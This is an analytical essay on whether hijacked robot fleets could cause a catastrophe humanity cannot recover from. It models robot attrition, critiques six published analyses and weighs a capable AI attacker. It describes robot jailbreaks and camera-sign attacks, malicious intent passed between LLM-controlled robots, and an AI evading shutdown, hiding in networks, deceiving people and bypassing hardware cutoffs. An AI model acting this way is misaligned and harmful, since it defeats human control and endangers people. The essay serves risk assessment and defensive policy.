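Governments can check how dependent they have become on robots. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend that organizations assess whether they could return decisions to people, which requires keeping enough human expertise. They write about decision-making, but the same test suits repair work. A power company could switch off its repair robots for a week each year and see what its staff can still fix.

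### How long a robot force would last

Hijacked robots also need repairs. If each of a humanoid's 23 main joints has a 10% chance of failing within 7,000 hours of movement, the chance that all of them still work at that point is 0.9^23, or about 9%. With unlimited charging, Unitree's G1 can move for at most 12.6 hours a day, and at that rate it would reach 7,000 hours in about 18 months. Falls, dust, rain and attacks by people would make the joints fail sooner.

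A simple model shows what the attacker needs to replace:

Robots next month = robots now × (1 − share lost per month) + new robots per month

Suppose the attacker starts with a million robots and loses 10% a month to wear, destruction and cleaning by their owners.

| Months | No new robots | 1,000 new robots a month | 100,000 new robots a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
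| 12 | 282,000 | 290,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 24 | 80,000 | 89,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 60 | 1,800 | 12,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the attacker lost 10% of his robots a month, a small factory would eventually sustain a force of about 10,000. Keeping all one million would take 1.2 million new robots a year, which equals the highest forecast for worldwide humanoid shipments in 2030. The 10% loss rate also favors the attacker. If the number of infected robots halved every 60 days, he would lose about 29% a month.

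Robots could slow the decline by repairing some broken robots with parts from others. If every three broken robots provided enough parts to restore one, the monthly loss would fall from 10% to about 6.7%. After five years, about 16,000 of the original million would remain.

Robots already do some of the work of making robots. The Japanese company Fanuc has long operated a factory where robots assemble other robots and can run unattended for as long as 30 days. In February 2025, Apptronik, an American humanoid maker, and the manufacturer Jabil announced plans to test humanoids on tasks such as sorting and delivering parts. The companies aimed to have them eventually help build more humanoids. The Walker S2 can also do a simple form of upkeep by changing its own battery.

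Columbia University researchers went further in 2025 with simple robots made of magnetic rods. The robots could join together and attach more rods to themselves, which made them better at moving. But people had built the rods, which contained motors and batteries.

These examples cover assembly and a few kinds of upkeep. A self-sustaining force would also need to mine and refine metals, make bearings, magnets, batteries and computer chips, transport all of them, and repair the machines used for each step. Assembly is the easiest part to automate because people can prepare the factory and deliver identical parts. An attacker who seized Fanuc's factory would still depend on its suppliers, and defenders could stop production by cutting off electricity or one essential component.

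An attacker might keep the supply chain running with people it has coerced, paid or deceived. The force would then depend on humans, who could refuse to work, sabotage the equipment or tell others what is happening. A hostile state would have less difficulty because it could use its own factories and citizens, but then little of its strength would come from the original security flaw.

The obstacle could shrink as automation spreads. If robots ran mines, chip plants and power stations with almost no human help, an AI that hijacked all of them might gain a working supply chain. That much automation would also leave fewer people with repair skills, so both arguments depend on how much work robots have taken over. Today's robots haven't taken over enough to cause a severe loss of skills or to keep an independent force supplied.

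### One blow or years of opposition

After a single attack, survivors can begin repairs as soon as the robots stop, and the attacker can no longer control whether they rebuild. For the disaster to be permanent, the damage itself would have to prevent recovery, and most physical damage from robots is repairable.

If the attacker keeps destroying what people repair, it is much clearer how recovery could fail, but the attacker must stay in control for years. If defenders have a 5% chance each month of finding a way to disable the whole force, the attacker has a 54% chance (0.95^12) of lasting one year and about a 5% chance of lasting five. Robots wearing out would lower both chances.

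A small force might still do great damage without fighting every survivor if it could find the few plants that make transformers and ambush the crews repairing power lines. People would respond by guarding those sites, building smaller local systems that don't depend on them and fixing equipment in secret. Ukraine has kept repairing its grid under Russian attack, but with foreign help that might not be available in a worldwide attack.

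An AI attacker could also survive the loss of its robots by hiding in computer networks and hijacking new machines when people switch them on. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises on a similar crisis. Players acting as senior American officials first faced a massive cyberattack. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. In this scenario, the AI also controlled robots, drones, and power and water systems.

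Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread that far. They wanted secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines, including robots. The researchers had written the attack into the scenario for each two-hour game, so the exercises provide no evidence that AI agents could carry it out. The exercises do suggest recovery would need some equipment the attacker couldn't reach through a network.

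Continued opposition would also weaken Rodriguez's argument about separate groups of survivors. Droughts and epidemics might strike each group independently, but a single attacker could hunt all of them. If there were a 5% chance that the attacker would find and destroy every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, instead of the 1 in 3,000 in her example with 800 groups. But the robots would have to reach remote mountains and islands, and keep themselves charged and repaired in places where the survivors had no electricity.

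## What published analyses argue and what they assume

Nobody has publicly carried an attack on robots past the early steps, so anyone who warns of a robot catastrophe has to rely on argument for the later ones. How much argument they need depends on what they claim. The researchers who audited Unitree's G1 looked for security flaws in one humanoid and found them. They didn't claim that the flaws threatened civilization, so they don't need an argument about recovery, but an author who writes that robots may endanger humanity does.

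### Six works, step by step

Six works show the range of published analyses. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, by Vermeer and colleagues at RAND (September 2025), is written for policymakers. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues (2018), is a broad survey that includes hacked robots. Robey and colleagues tested their RoboPAIR program on three systems and then judged how dangerous the technology was. *Embodied AI*, by Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), classifies the risks of AI systems that act through machines. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue for a new field of robot safety research in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sienicki and Sienicki ask how AI of any kind could eliminate humanity.

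The table adds a fourth grade, "not claimed", for a step the author doesn't rely on. The table covers only the route through hijacked robots. For Perlo and colleagues, it covers their account of risks but not their policy proposals.

| Work | Compromise | Spread | Persistence | Evasion of shutdown | Mass harm | Recovery failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermeer and colleagues | Argued | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Illustrated | Not claimed |
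| Brundage and colleagues | Argued | Argued | Illustrated, for other devices | Argued, for drones | Illustrated | Not claimed |
| Robey and colleagues | Argued | Not claimed | Not claimed | Not claimed | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| Perlo and colleagues | Argued | Not claimed | Not claimed | Not claimed | Illustrated | Not claimed |
| Alt and colleagues | Argued | Assumed | Not claimed | Argued | Illustrated | Not claimed |
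| Sienicki and Sienicki | Not claimed | Not claimed | Not claimed | Argued, for AI in general | Not claimed | Not claimed |

Five of the six analyses argue that attackers can take over a robot, the step with the best evidence. None argues that a robot attack would leave the survivors unable to rebuild.

### RAND's case

Vermeer and colleagues hedge more than their title suggests. They expect robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and they think existing security practices could contain the risks if companies applied them properly. Their worst cases require both artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and mobile robots with skillful hands and enough onboard computing to run AGI.

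For the first step, they argue that robots are cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical parts, and that attackers can hack such systems, so robots are "potentially vulnerable to adversarial hacking and control". The argument is sound but thinly supported, because the security works they cite are general surveys and standards, and they describe no attack on an actual robot. UniPwn became public in the same month as their paper, so later research has supported this step better than they did.

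The paper's argument that an attack could spread depends on one sentence, in which a sophisticated adversary "could conceivably exploit a vulnerability common to many robots". "Conceivably" means only that this is possible. The paper doesn't identify a shared component, estimate how many robots might contain it or explain how the attacker would reach them.

RAND gives a large number of robots, but that number combines mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones, and a single flaw is unlikely to affect all three. Its sources include a Goldman Sachs forecast that partially autonomous cars will make up 10% of new vehicle sales by 2030, which would be 9 million cars at roughly 90 million sales a year worldwide. Another source forecasts shipments of 2.8 million mobile robots in 2030. If RAND used both forecasts this way, cars that still need a driver could outnumber the mobile robots by more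 than three to one.

The chart compares these global projections with the size of the American federal workforce, including the military. From this, the authors conclude that the robots operating in the United States will vastly outnumber the officials who protect the public from them. A global count can't establish how many robots will be in the United States. Even an accurate American count would be of little use in estimating how far an attack could spread, because that depends on how many of the robots share a flaw.

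One passage offers a better reason, which is that China might be able to use robots for large-scale spying and sabotage if Chinese companies became the main suppliers to the United States. This is a real argument that an attack could spread to many robots, because a supplier doesn't need to find a flaw. China's large share of humanoid shipments strengthens the argument. But it applies to one government and its companies, and gives no reason to think that an outside hacker or an escaped AI could do the same.

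The paper barely discusses persistence. Its list of threats includes a "continuing campaign of violence" and an insurgency, both of which would require attackers to keep control for weeks or months, but it doesn't explain how they would keep control through updates and cleanup. Its most relevant proposal is regular updates at wired charging stations, which would deliver urgent fixes and so make persistence harder.

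Shutdown appears mainly as something for regulators to build. Vermeer and colleagues propose safe-shutdown receivers and a secure channel through which people could steer malfunctioning or hijacked robots away from danger. They don't examine the emergency stops, batteries and circuit breakers that exist now. They write that attackers might hijack robots en masse and misuse them "before human authorities could regain control". They assume that the attack moves faster than the response, but their wording also implies that the authorities eventually regain control, which fits a severe attack lasting hours or days much better than a permanent disaster.

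The port scenario illustrates mass harm, but on a regional scale. The paper mentions humanity twice. The introduction describes hackable robots as a possible vulnerability for American national security, "if not humanity", and the conclusion refers to the security of the United States "and possibly humanity". Nothing in between supports the claim about humanity. The reference list also omits RAND's own study of extinction risk, which is understandable in a paper about American security but is another reason not to treat those two phrases as findings.

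### Why an individual can't cause a catastrophe in RAND's table

Vermeer and colleagues sort attackers into adversary states, organized groups and individuals. For each, they list possible effects at four levels of severity: intimidation, violence, considerable damage and catastrophic damage. At the catastrophic level, a state could wage general warfare with people, AI and robots together, and a group could carry out several mass-casualty events. For an individual, the most severe effect listed is one mass-casualty event, which counts as considerable damage, and the entry for catastrophic damage is only a dash.

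The paper doesn't explain the dash. It presumably reflects an assumption that one person lacks the money, helpers and explosives for anything larger, which is reasonable. But if a flaw shared by many robots were enough to cause a catastrophe, any individual who found it could cause one, since the Shark case showed that one person can sometimes reach a very large fleet. The dash therefore implies that a catastrophe depends heavily on what the attacker has besides the flaw.

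It also fits poorly with the paper's imagined AI agents that offer robot hijacking for hire. Someone who could rent such an agent would gain much of an organized group's technical ability, though not its supply of explosives, and might then deserve an entry in the last column.

The table has no separate row for an AI acting alone, but the paper's text lists it alongside "highly capable adversaries" as something that could coordinate large attacks. The paper also excludes robots that a hostile country builds for war, so any harm from them shouldn't count towards the "general warfare" entry, although a real war would probably involve many of them.

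### What researchers could see in 2018

Brundage and colleagues gave a better explanation than RAND did seven years later of how an attack could affect many robots at once. They pointed out that one server may control many robots, or that many robots may run identical AI and encounter the same misleading input. A single attack could then cause simultaneous failures "on an otherwise implausible scale". Their worst case was an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons. The Shark flaw later showed that a real fleet, in this case of robot vacuums, can be exposed to attack through a shared server.

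Their robot scenarios are less useful as evidence. In the best-developed one, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb follows a ministry's own robots into the building and kills the finance minister. The attacker had bought the robot for cash, so no robot is hacked. Another scenario follows malicious software that infects hundreds of millions of phones, laptops and household devices. Its makers keep adding new exploits, and defenders stop it only with countermeasures that ruin millions of devices. The scenario illustrates spread and persistence, but the victims lose data and money, and no robot hurts anyone. The researchers said they chose their scenarios to illustrate possible attacks, not as definitive forecasts.

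Published analyses give reasons to think that drone attacks would be hard to stop. Radar, nets and other defenses are expensive, so they protect airports and military bases but not ordinary crowds. This argument applies whether the attacker hijacked the drones or bought them, but only to stopping them by physical force. A drone over an undefended crowd can still come down if it loses power or its control signal.

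The survey also noted that DJI had about 70% of the consumer drone market. The researchers saw this as an opportunity, because a regulator could improve most drones by setting rules for a few companies. The same concentration also means that a single flaw could expose more drones.

Some of the survey is out of date. In 2018 its authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but by 2026 AI agents had broken into real organizations. Those break-ins support the survey's general forecast about hacking. They don't supply the missing steps between a hacked robot and a catastrophe, which its authors never claimed to supply.

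### "Not yet"

Robey and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their technology "does not pose a truly catastrophic risk *yet*", italicizing "yet". Their reasons were that the three systems they attacked lacked the awareness and reasoning to carry out harmful actions without targeted prompts in specific situations, and that attacking two of the systems required physical access to the robot.

Both of the 2024 reasons have weakened, so anyone who relied only on them should be less confident in the verdict. Language models are now much more capable than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which ran those robots. Other researchers have since shown that an attacker can mislead a robot without touching it, by putting a sign in front of its camera.

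The researchers' claim that the immediate danger was limited may still be correct for reasons they didn't discuss, such as the small number of capable robots and their short battery life. They didn't examine how an attack would spread or survive a response. They made the claim while explaining why it was responsible to publish their attack method, which gave them some incentive to make it. Yet they also argued that researchers should find such weaknesses as early as possible, because fully autonomous robots were closer than ever. Their claim is best read as an expert judgment about three systems at one time.

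### Risks that don't need a hijacker

Perlo and colleagues describe how a jailbroken robot might detonate explosives or deliberately run into people. They support this with research on jailbreaks, but Robey, who led the RoboPAIR work, is one of the five authors, so their paper is weak independent support for his findings. They don't explain how an attacker would get from one jailbroken robot to many.

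The largest danger Perlo and colleagues describe is a concentration of power. Owners of robot fleets would depend less on workers, and customers would depend more on the owners. Perlo and colleagues suggest that this could even help someone carry out a coup. The robots could be obeying their rightful owner, in which case better security against hackers wouldn't prevent the coup. The paper mentions this possibility only briefly and focuses mainly on civilian uses, although military and police robots would probably matter most to anyone seizing a government.

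Alt and colleagues also worry about coups, because a ruler with enough robots might no longer need thousands of soldiers to agree. They openly describe their list of larger risks as "current intuitions". The post also announces Convergent Robotics, the research organization they are founding, so they have an interest in persuading readers that the field needs more work, though that doesn't make their reasons wrong.

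The best argument in these analyses is that stopping a deployed fleet could be slow, because the company may have to send people to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. If a maker has 100,000 robots in the field and 500 technicians who can each disable ten a day, disabling them all would take 20 days. A permanent network connection would let the maker stop the robots much faster, but it would also give attackers another way in.

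Owners can switch off most household robots themselves, so the argument is strongest for robots that are at unattended sites or have become dangerous to approach.

Alt and colleagues add that a robot with physical access to its own hardware might remove its safety devices. Even a cutoff that doesn't depend on software would be vulnerable, since a robot with good enough hands could bypass the wiring on itself or another robot. They don't cite a case of a robot doing this. Manufacturers could make such tampering harder by placing the cutoff inside a sealed joint, or by designing the robot to lose power if anything disturbs the wiring.

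They also warn of "irreversible physical harm at scale", using "irreversible" for effects that nobody can undo, such as an injury or a chemical release. A society can suffer a great deal of irreversible harm and still recover. They worry about permanent loss through dependence, as people forget how to do work that machines have taken over and buildings and cities change to suit the machines. They compare this to the difficulty of redesigning cities built for cars. The comparison supports the earlier worry about missing repair skills, but it describes a gradual change that requires no attack.

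### What Sienicki and Sienicki would ask for

Sienicki and Sienicki set a standard that the other works don't meet. They draw a possible route to an existential outcome as stages joined by arrows and insist that "each arrow requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument", so evidence for one stage doesn't carry over to the next.

Their framework also distinguishes two kinds of spread. An attacker may gain control of more and more robots, or the damage may pass from one service to another, as when a power failure disrupts communications and delays repairs. For a modest number of robots to cause a disaster, the damage would have to spread extensively between services. Sienicki and Sienicki note that models of linked networks show how failures can cascade, but that applying them to real infrastructure requires evidence about its connections and backups. None of the robot analyses above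 provides that evidence for a worldwide attack.

They divide the total risk of an existential outcome in two:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that, after a catastrophe, people still avoid extinction, permanent collapse and permanent loss of control over their future. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% and Q is 90%. The chance of a catastrophe that leads to one of these outcomes is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If a gradual loss of human control adds another 0.2%, the total is 0.3%. Even a thorough analysis of violent robot attacks could address only the 0.1% that comes from catastrophes.

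The equation organizes an estimate, but Sienicki and Sienicki don't calculate a probability of extinction. They also don't study robots, saying only that a robotic body gives an AI more options and that an AI can have serious effects without one. Their article therefore doesn't support the robot scenario, which is outside its scope.

### How a security flaw becomes the end of the world

Technical researchers often use terms associated with catastrophe for smaller events. In *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled machines, an "attack chain" is a local sequence that usually ends with a robot moving unsafely. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) gives property damage, violence and law breaking as examples of harm from misuse. This narrower scope is appropriate for work that aims to make robots safer.

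"Fleet" also has several meanings. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in robots that run on large AI models, cites an experiment with a team of robots controlled by language models. By compromising one robot, the researchers could pass malicious intent to the others and make them act dangerously together. An attack can spread this way without a flaw in the radio software. But these robots were already cooperating and exchanging messages, so the same method would not reach a stranger's robot outside the team.

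Claims about the results tend to get stronger outside technical papers. Piacente (2026), in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad pueden ser fácilmente hackeados*, reports on the audit of Unitree's G1 and says the robot could potentially launch a large-scale cyberattack. The audit describes an AI program on the robot that could move from gathering information to attacking the systems around it. That supports a warning about the building's network, but it is weaker support for the claim that an attack could be large-scale.

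Recorded Future (2026), a company that sells information about security threats, argues that the Unitree Bluetooth flaw could lead to a "fleet-level compromise" and something like "a physical botnet". It refers to nearby robots and "multiple units", so its claim is narrower than "fleet-level" suggests. Joe Rooke, a director at the company's research group, went further in interviews. He said that robots "can be turned on their human operators" (Fierce Network, *Hacked humanoid robots are an emerging security threat*) and described the worst case as "an I, Robot situation with no coming back" (The Register, *'Botnets in physical form' are top humanoid robot risk*).

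That last phrase is a claim that recovery would fail, and the quoted remarks include no reason for it. *I, Robot* is also an odd example, because the defenders in the film end the attack. A central computer, which plays the role of a fleet cloud, turns household robots against people, and the robots stop when the heroes destroy the computer.

One online essay, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, does sketch a route to human extinction. It describes an AI that takes power in one country by manipulating and cooperating with people, builds a large robot infrastructure there, and then uses biological weapons, nuclear weapons and robot swarms against everyone else. Because this AI makes its own robots, it doesn't need to hack a fleet or stop the manufacturer from regaining control, so the essay doesn't support the claim about a shared flaw.

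Critics have tended to attack the form of such arguments more than the robot scenario itself. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) faults well-known arguments about superintelligence and gradual loss of human influence for showing only that disaster is conceivable and not helping anyone decide what to do. The first criticism could also be made of RAND's paper, since its account of spread rests on what an adversary "could conceivably" do, but the second doesn't apply because most of the paper consists of specific proposals.

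### Is it fair to demand evidence so early?

Vermeer and colleagues argue for publishing policy papers without waiting for proof of every step, because policymakers should act before a catastrophe or near miss, while changes to designs and standards are still cheap. *Dark Speculation* (2025) defends early warnings more generally, arguing that researchers must speculate systematically about catastrophes, and quantify them where they can, before they can evaluate AI risks at all.

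These analyses are right about the timing. Unitree told researchers that it could fix one of the G1's radio flaws only in new hardware, so to help the robots already sold, a warning would have had to come before the company designed them.

An early warning justifies cheap measures more easily than expensive ones. Suppose a rule would halve the yearly chance of a robot attack that costs $1 trillion. If the rule costs $2 billion a year, it pays for itself when that chance is above 0.4%. If it costs $200 billion a year, the chance has to be above 40%. A power cutoff that software can't override is probably near the cheap end, and it also prevents ordinary accidents. Banning the most capable robots would cost far more, so it needs much better evidence. RAND's analysis acknowledges that few, if any, comprehensive restrictions are free of economic costs.

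They point to aviation agencies as precedents but admit that the comparison is imperfect. Two of the three agencies they name followed disasters. Congress created what became the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, and the Transportation Security Administration after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These agencies show that institutions can manage a danger everyone has seen, but they provide less evidence that governments can judge a danger correctly before it occurs.

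The defense explains why an author might publish an incomplete argument and why a government might respond with inexpensive precautions, but it doesn't make any of the missing steps more likely.

### Could a capable AI supply the missing steps?

Another defense is that the gaps look large only because readers imagine a human attacker. A highly capable AI might find flaws in several fleets, take them over at the same time, keep updates from removing its programs and direct each robot individually. The steps would again be correlated, because the same skill would help with all of them.

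The reply is strongest where the obstacle is software. Compromise and spread are largely software problems, as is much of persistence, and AI tools already help people find software flaws. Skill helps much less with physical limits. A better hacker can't make a two-hour battery last all day, give a robot vacuum hands or increase the number of humanoid robots in a city. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same distinction, separating an AI's cognitive ability from its resources, authority and capacity to coordinate with others.

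An AI might get around physical limits by using people. It could pay someone to deliver explosives, send false reports to delay the police or persuade staff at a charging site that nothing was wrong. This seems plausible before an attack, because the helpers wouldn't know what they were helping with. Using people this way becomes much harder once robots have started killing people and the AI needs help in many countries for weeks. An author who relies on persuasion has to explain why it would still work then.

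In the invented example near the start, the strong attacker had about a 5% chance of completing all five steps. If an AI raised the chances of the first three steps to 100%, the total would rise only to 7%, because the attacker would still have a 70% chance of evading shutdown and a 10% chance of then causing irrecoverable harm. To raise the total much further, the AI would have to improve the odds of the last step, on which the published analyses are least informative.

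An author can of course imagine a still more capable attacker. The estimate then has two parts:

P(catastrophe without recovery by this route) = P(such an attacker exists and tries) × P(all five steps succeed, given that attacker)

If "highly capable" means "able to complete all five steps", the attacker's chance of success is 1 by definition. We learn nothing about robots from that, and the risk depends entirely on how likely such an attacker is to appear and try. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a strong AI hacker will try this within some period, and a 5% chance that it will succeed if it tries. The risk is 1%. Now suppose there is only a 0.5% chance that an AI able to overcome every obstacle will appear and try in the same period. It is certain to succeed if it tries, so the risk is 0.5%. The risk is lower because the second attacker is twenty times as likely to succeed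 but only one-fortieth as likely to appear and try.

The attacker must also want the outcome. The states in RAND's table may have the ability, but they would have to live in the world they had ruined. Some groups have had more extreme aims. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, yet its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. A hostile AI is the attacker most likely to combine sufficient ability with such a motive, so an analysis's conclusions depend heavily on what it assumes about that AI. In Scientific American, Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios in RAND's extinction study could happen by accident, and that each would be "immensely challenging to carry out", even for an AI that wanted to kill everyone.

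Assuming a capable AI attacker therefore partly explains how robots could be compromised and how the attack could spread. For defeating shutdown, causing mass harm and preventing recovery, it mostly replaces an assumption about the robots with one about the attacker. It also makes the shared flaw less important, because an AI that could defeat every shutdown method and prevent recovery worldwide could probably buy robots, build them or persuade people to hand them over. Fixing the flaw would remove only one of its options.

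Experiments could replace some of these assumptions with evidence. Researchers could let an AI agent attack an isolated fleet of real robots while defenders tried to retake the fleet. They could record how many robots the agent still controlled after an hour, a day and a week, and how many stopped when someone used a hardwired cutoff. Alt and colleagues plan adversarial tests on real robots, though they haven't described one like this. Even a large test would measure only persistence and shutdown, because no laboratory can test whether the world would rebuild.
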